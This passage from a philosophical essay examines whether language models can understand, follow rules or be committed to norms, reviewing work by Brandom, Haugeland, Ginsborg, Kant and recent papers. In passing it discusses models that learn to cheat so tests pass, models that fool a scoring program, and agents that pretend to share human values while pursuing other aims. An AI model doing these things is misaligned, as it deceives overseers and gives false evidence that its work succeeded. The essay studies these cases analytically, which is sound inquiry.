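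This is a convincing account of who should answer for a machine's mistakes, but a less convincing account of competence, which is an ability. A foreigner whom nobody in the town will listen to has no standing there, but she can still see that the baker has given her less bread than she paid for. Fenoglio could reply that the foreigner learned this norm in another community, where people did hold her responsible. But then her competence comes from her history or from what she can do, not from her present standing.

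Arai and Tsugawa use Brandom to reach a conclusion more favourable to language models. Inferentialism explains a sentence's meaning by its place in people's reasoning, without starting from a link between words and things or from a speaker's intentions. This seems to suit a system that learned language from text. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a language model can also infer "coloured" from "red" and withdraw "red" when told that the light is misleading. To exclude such models, Brandom's followers have to rely on the claim that models take no responsibility for what they say.

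Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on training from human feedback. Haugeland's objection applies directly to this theory. The theory also departs from Brandom, who holds that even the whole community's score can be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and the way language models work.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models cannot plausibly have these intentions. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models seem to understand language because they exploit text that human experience and practices have already made meaningful.

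Floridi and colleagues count a model's output as a hallucination if it supports a conclusion that a well-informed person could not have drawn from reliable human sources. An output can pass this test and still be false if those sources contain the same falsehood, so even the best possible score against human knowledge would not guarantee truth. They define truth separately.

Haugeland thought that computers failed to understand because they don't "give a damn". Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies this to language models and argues that understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. The walker illustrates part of the idea, since she would never correct her first sighting if she didn't care whether her sightings fitted together. A machine could perhaps persist in resolving such conflicts, but that would leave open whether anything *mattered* to it,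 which Lemelin thinks understanding requires.

### Rules in the network, and what they are for

One can also look for norms in a system's internal structure. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's idea of *tacit knowledge* of a rule. A program has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is written down for it to look up. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. It has tacit knowledge of one of these rules if an internal structure corresponding to that rule causes its answers.

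Davies did not think neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that language models can and cites preliminary evidence that some do. In one study, researchers found where a model stored the Eiffel Tower's location and changed it from Paris to Berlin. The model's answers to related questions then changed to match. One answer, for instance, put the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

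This partly answers Kripke's sceptic. The bookkeeper's past answers could not distinguish adding from quadding, but the procedure that produced them might, as it did for the network that added by combining angles. But a system can have tacit knowledge without having a view about what is correct. The edited model applied its false belief about the tower as consistently as the true one, and the male hoverfly has an internal structure that makes it turn by the right rule.

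The selection-based account adds a standard based on why training produced the structure. Where cheating earned rewards, it did so by making the tests pass, and working code contributed nothing. The cheating routine's function is therefore to make tests pass, and it does that very well. The model also has the purpose its designers gave it, as a calculator does, and by that standard it fails. So the selection-based account allows trained systems to answer to norms, but they may be the wrong ones. The function is also indeterminate again wherever an answer won approval both because it was true and because it sounded convincing.

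Copies of a trained model are less of a problem for the account than the bookkeeper's lightning-made copy. A company deploys copies of a model because the original did well, so each copy inherits the history that gave the original's states their functions. A file that contained the same numbers by accident would have no functions, although its users could not tell the difference.

Ginsborg holds that a system follows a rule only if it takes its answers to be appropriate. Neither structure nor history provides this attitude. The small networks that learned modular addition have the right dispositions, but nothing suggests that they take their answers to be appropriate, so on her account they resemble the parrot.

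A language model is a harder case because, when asked why it gave 42 after 40, it may generate text insisting that 42 comes next. In a child who has only learned to recite, such insistence is evidence of a sense of fit. It is much weaker evidence in a language model, which has been trained on countless texts in which people insist on right answers. The high probability the model assigns to 42 does not help either, since it measures only the model's disposition to produce 42. Ginsborg's account leaves open the possibility that machines have a sense of fit, but makes it very difficult to detect in them.

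### Reward as a reason

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, highlight a problem that Conitzer and colleagues raised about training on human feedback. When asked why it acted as it did, the trained agent can offer no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward", which is uninformative.

Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of choosing between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. They call the response *fitting* if someone gives the money because people are dying, but not if they give it because most of the doctors have brown eyes or because they want to look good, although the charity receives the same amount in each case. They distinguish whether a response is fitting from whether the action is right. A reward of one point for donating would reinforce all three ways of reaching the decision.

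The complaint is fair against anyone who offers the reward as a justification, but it does not show that a trained system cannot respond to reasons. If a woman explains her donation by saying that caring about others helped her ancestors to survive, she has not justified it, but she may still have donated because people were dying. Similarly, the history of training explains how a system came to decide as it does, and the system may still take into account the fact that people are dying.

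Researchers could investigate this by changing one fact at a time. If the model stopped recommending the donation when nobody was dying, but not when the doctors' eyes were blue, its recommendation would seem to depend on the deaths. Editing the model's internal representation of the deaths, as in the Eiffel Tower study, would provide stronger evidence. In the closest tests so far, models noticed such facts in short stories, but several missed them in cluttered ones. Current models therefore seem to respond to some genuine reasons. Nobody has shown that they do so because they take those reasons to require anything of them, which is what following a norm would mean.

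A machine might also recognise what a norm requires and not care. In *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity*, Müller discusses agents that pretend to share people's values while pursuing something else. Such agents may have become morally competent, but their competence is "fickle" about the normativity of ethical standards. Müller thinks making them safe requires conceiving of agents as constituted by norms, which sounds closer to Kant than to Hume.

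The pretence shows some competence, because an agent has to know what honesty looks like to fake it. A human hypocrite has the same knowledge, and people blame him because they think he could have acted on it. So deception alone does not show that a machine lacks normative competence. We would also have to know whether it could act on the norm when doing so brought no reward.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) quotes Akeel Bilgrami's view that a person committed to a norm must be ready to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and to try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein points out that conforming to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible under it, since a driver may be committed to the speed limit and still speed, and a car may never speed without being committed to the limit. Commitment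 is also more than a disposition to acquire dispositions, because a person may be disposed to become an addict without thinking that she ought to.

He proposes that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has a *meta-reflective* capacity towards it: when its internal limits change, it changes how it thinks so that it keeps pursuing the goal as well as those limits allow. A bookkeeper who notices that she is tired and switches from mental arithmetic to pencil and paper has this capacity, unlike a calculator with a failing battery. The more severe the limits under which a system can still do this, the stronger its commitment.

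An advantage of the proposal is that researchers could test it without first finding beliefs inside a network. They could, for example, cut the time a model has for working out an answer and see whether it switched to a better method for the time left. But a model that looked for less demanding ways of fooling the scoring program whenever its resources ran low would also appear strongly committed, in this case to its score. The test can distinguish this from a commitment to doing the task only in cases where the two require different actions. Even then, it would show how firmly the model pursues a goal, which doesn't establish that the model answers to a norm.

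### Can feedback become reflection?

Those who emphasise learning can reply that agents develop norms late. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees. A basic agent represents its surroundings, has goals, forms expectations, decides, plans and learns from errors in its expectations, all more or less independently. By this standard even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency. They list regulating oneself in the light of norms among the more sophisticated capacities, along with reflecting on oneself and understanding other minds.

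Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this. Humans and other animals modify their final goals as well as their plans. They also argue that independence helps learning, since AlphaZero played better as its makers removed human input. But AlphaZero didn't need human raters because the rules of chess determine who has won. A system that had to learn whether it is wrong to turn foreigners away would have no such rules to score it.

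The philosopher Yuk Hui makes a bolder claim for feedback in *Kant Machine* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The Thinking Machine*, describes Hui as tracing a single principle, recursion, through the history of machines, as mechanical execution becomes feedback, then learning, then reflection, which opens the way to autonomy. Hui connects reflection with Kant's *reflective judgement*, in which we start from a particular case and look for a rule.

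Lee objects that these forms of recursion have little in common. In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce an error. When the finished model writes, it generates each word based on the words before it, and its parameters normally stay the same. Neither process explains why the error matters. A system can repeatedly compare its output with a criterion and revise the output, but "repetition does not establish the criterion's authority". A program that tested whether everyone could act on a given principle, as Kant's moral law demands, would still be applying a test that somebody else had given it.

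Lee is right that repetition alone is not enough. The edited model would not have found out where the Eiffel Tower stands by checking the location it had stored a thousand times. But if a standard lacked authority over a learner merely because it came from outside, the standards children learn from others would lack authority too. The girl in the town got both her ideas about foreigners and her idea of fairness from other people. She begins to think for herself when she uses her idea of fairness to judge what she was taught about foreigners and concludes that the town is unfair.

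A language model has learned from text that contains both ideas, and it might refuse to turn foreigners away on the ground that doing so is unfair, even if refusing meant losing a reward. Lee could say that training fixed the model's standard of fairness too, so the model is like Kant's turnspit, which seems to move by itself once someone has wound it up. But Kant was using the turnspit to describe people. He argued that if earlier events determine all of a person's thoughts, she is no freer than the turnspit, even though her own thoughts move her. He held that people are nevertheless free, in a way that no account of events in time could explain. Readers who do not accept that kind of freedom will have to find another difference between the girl and the model.
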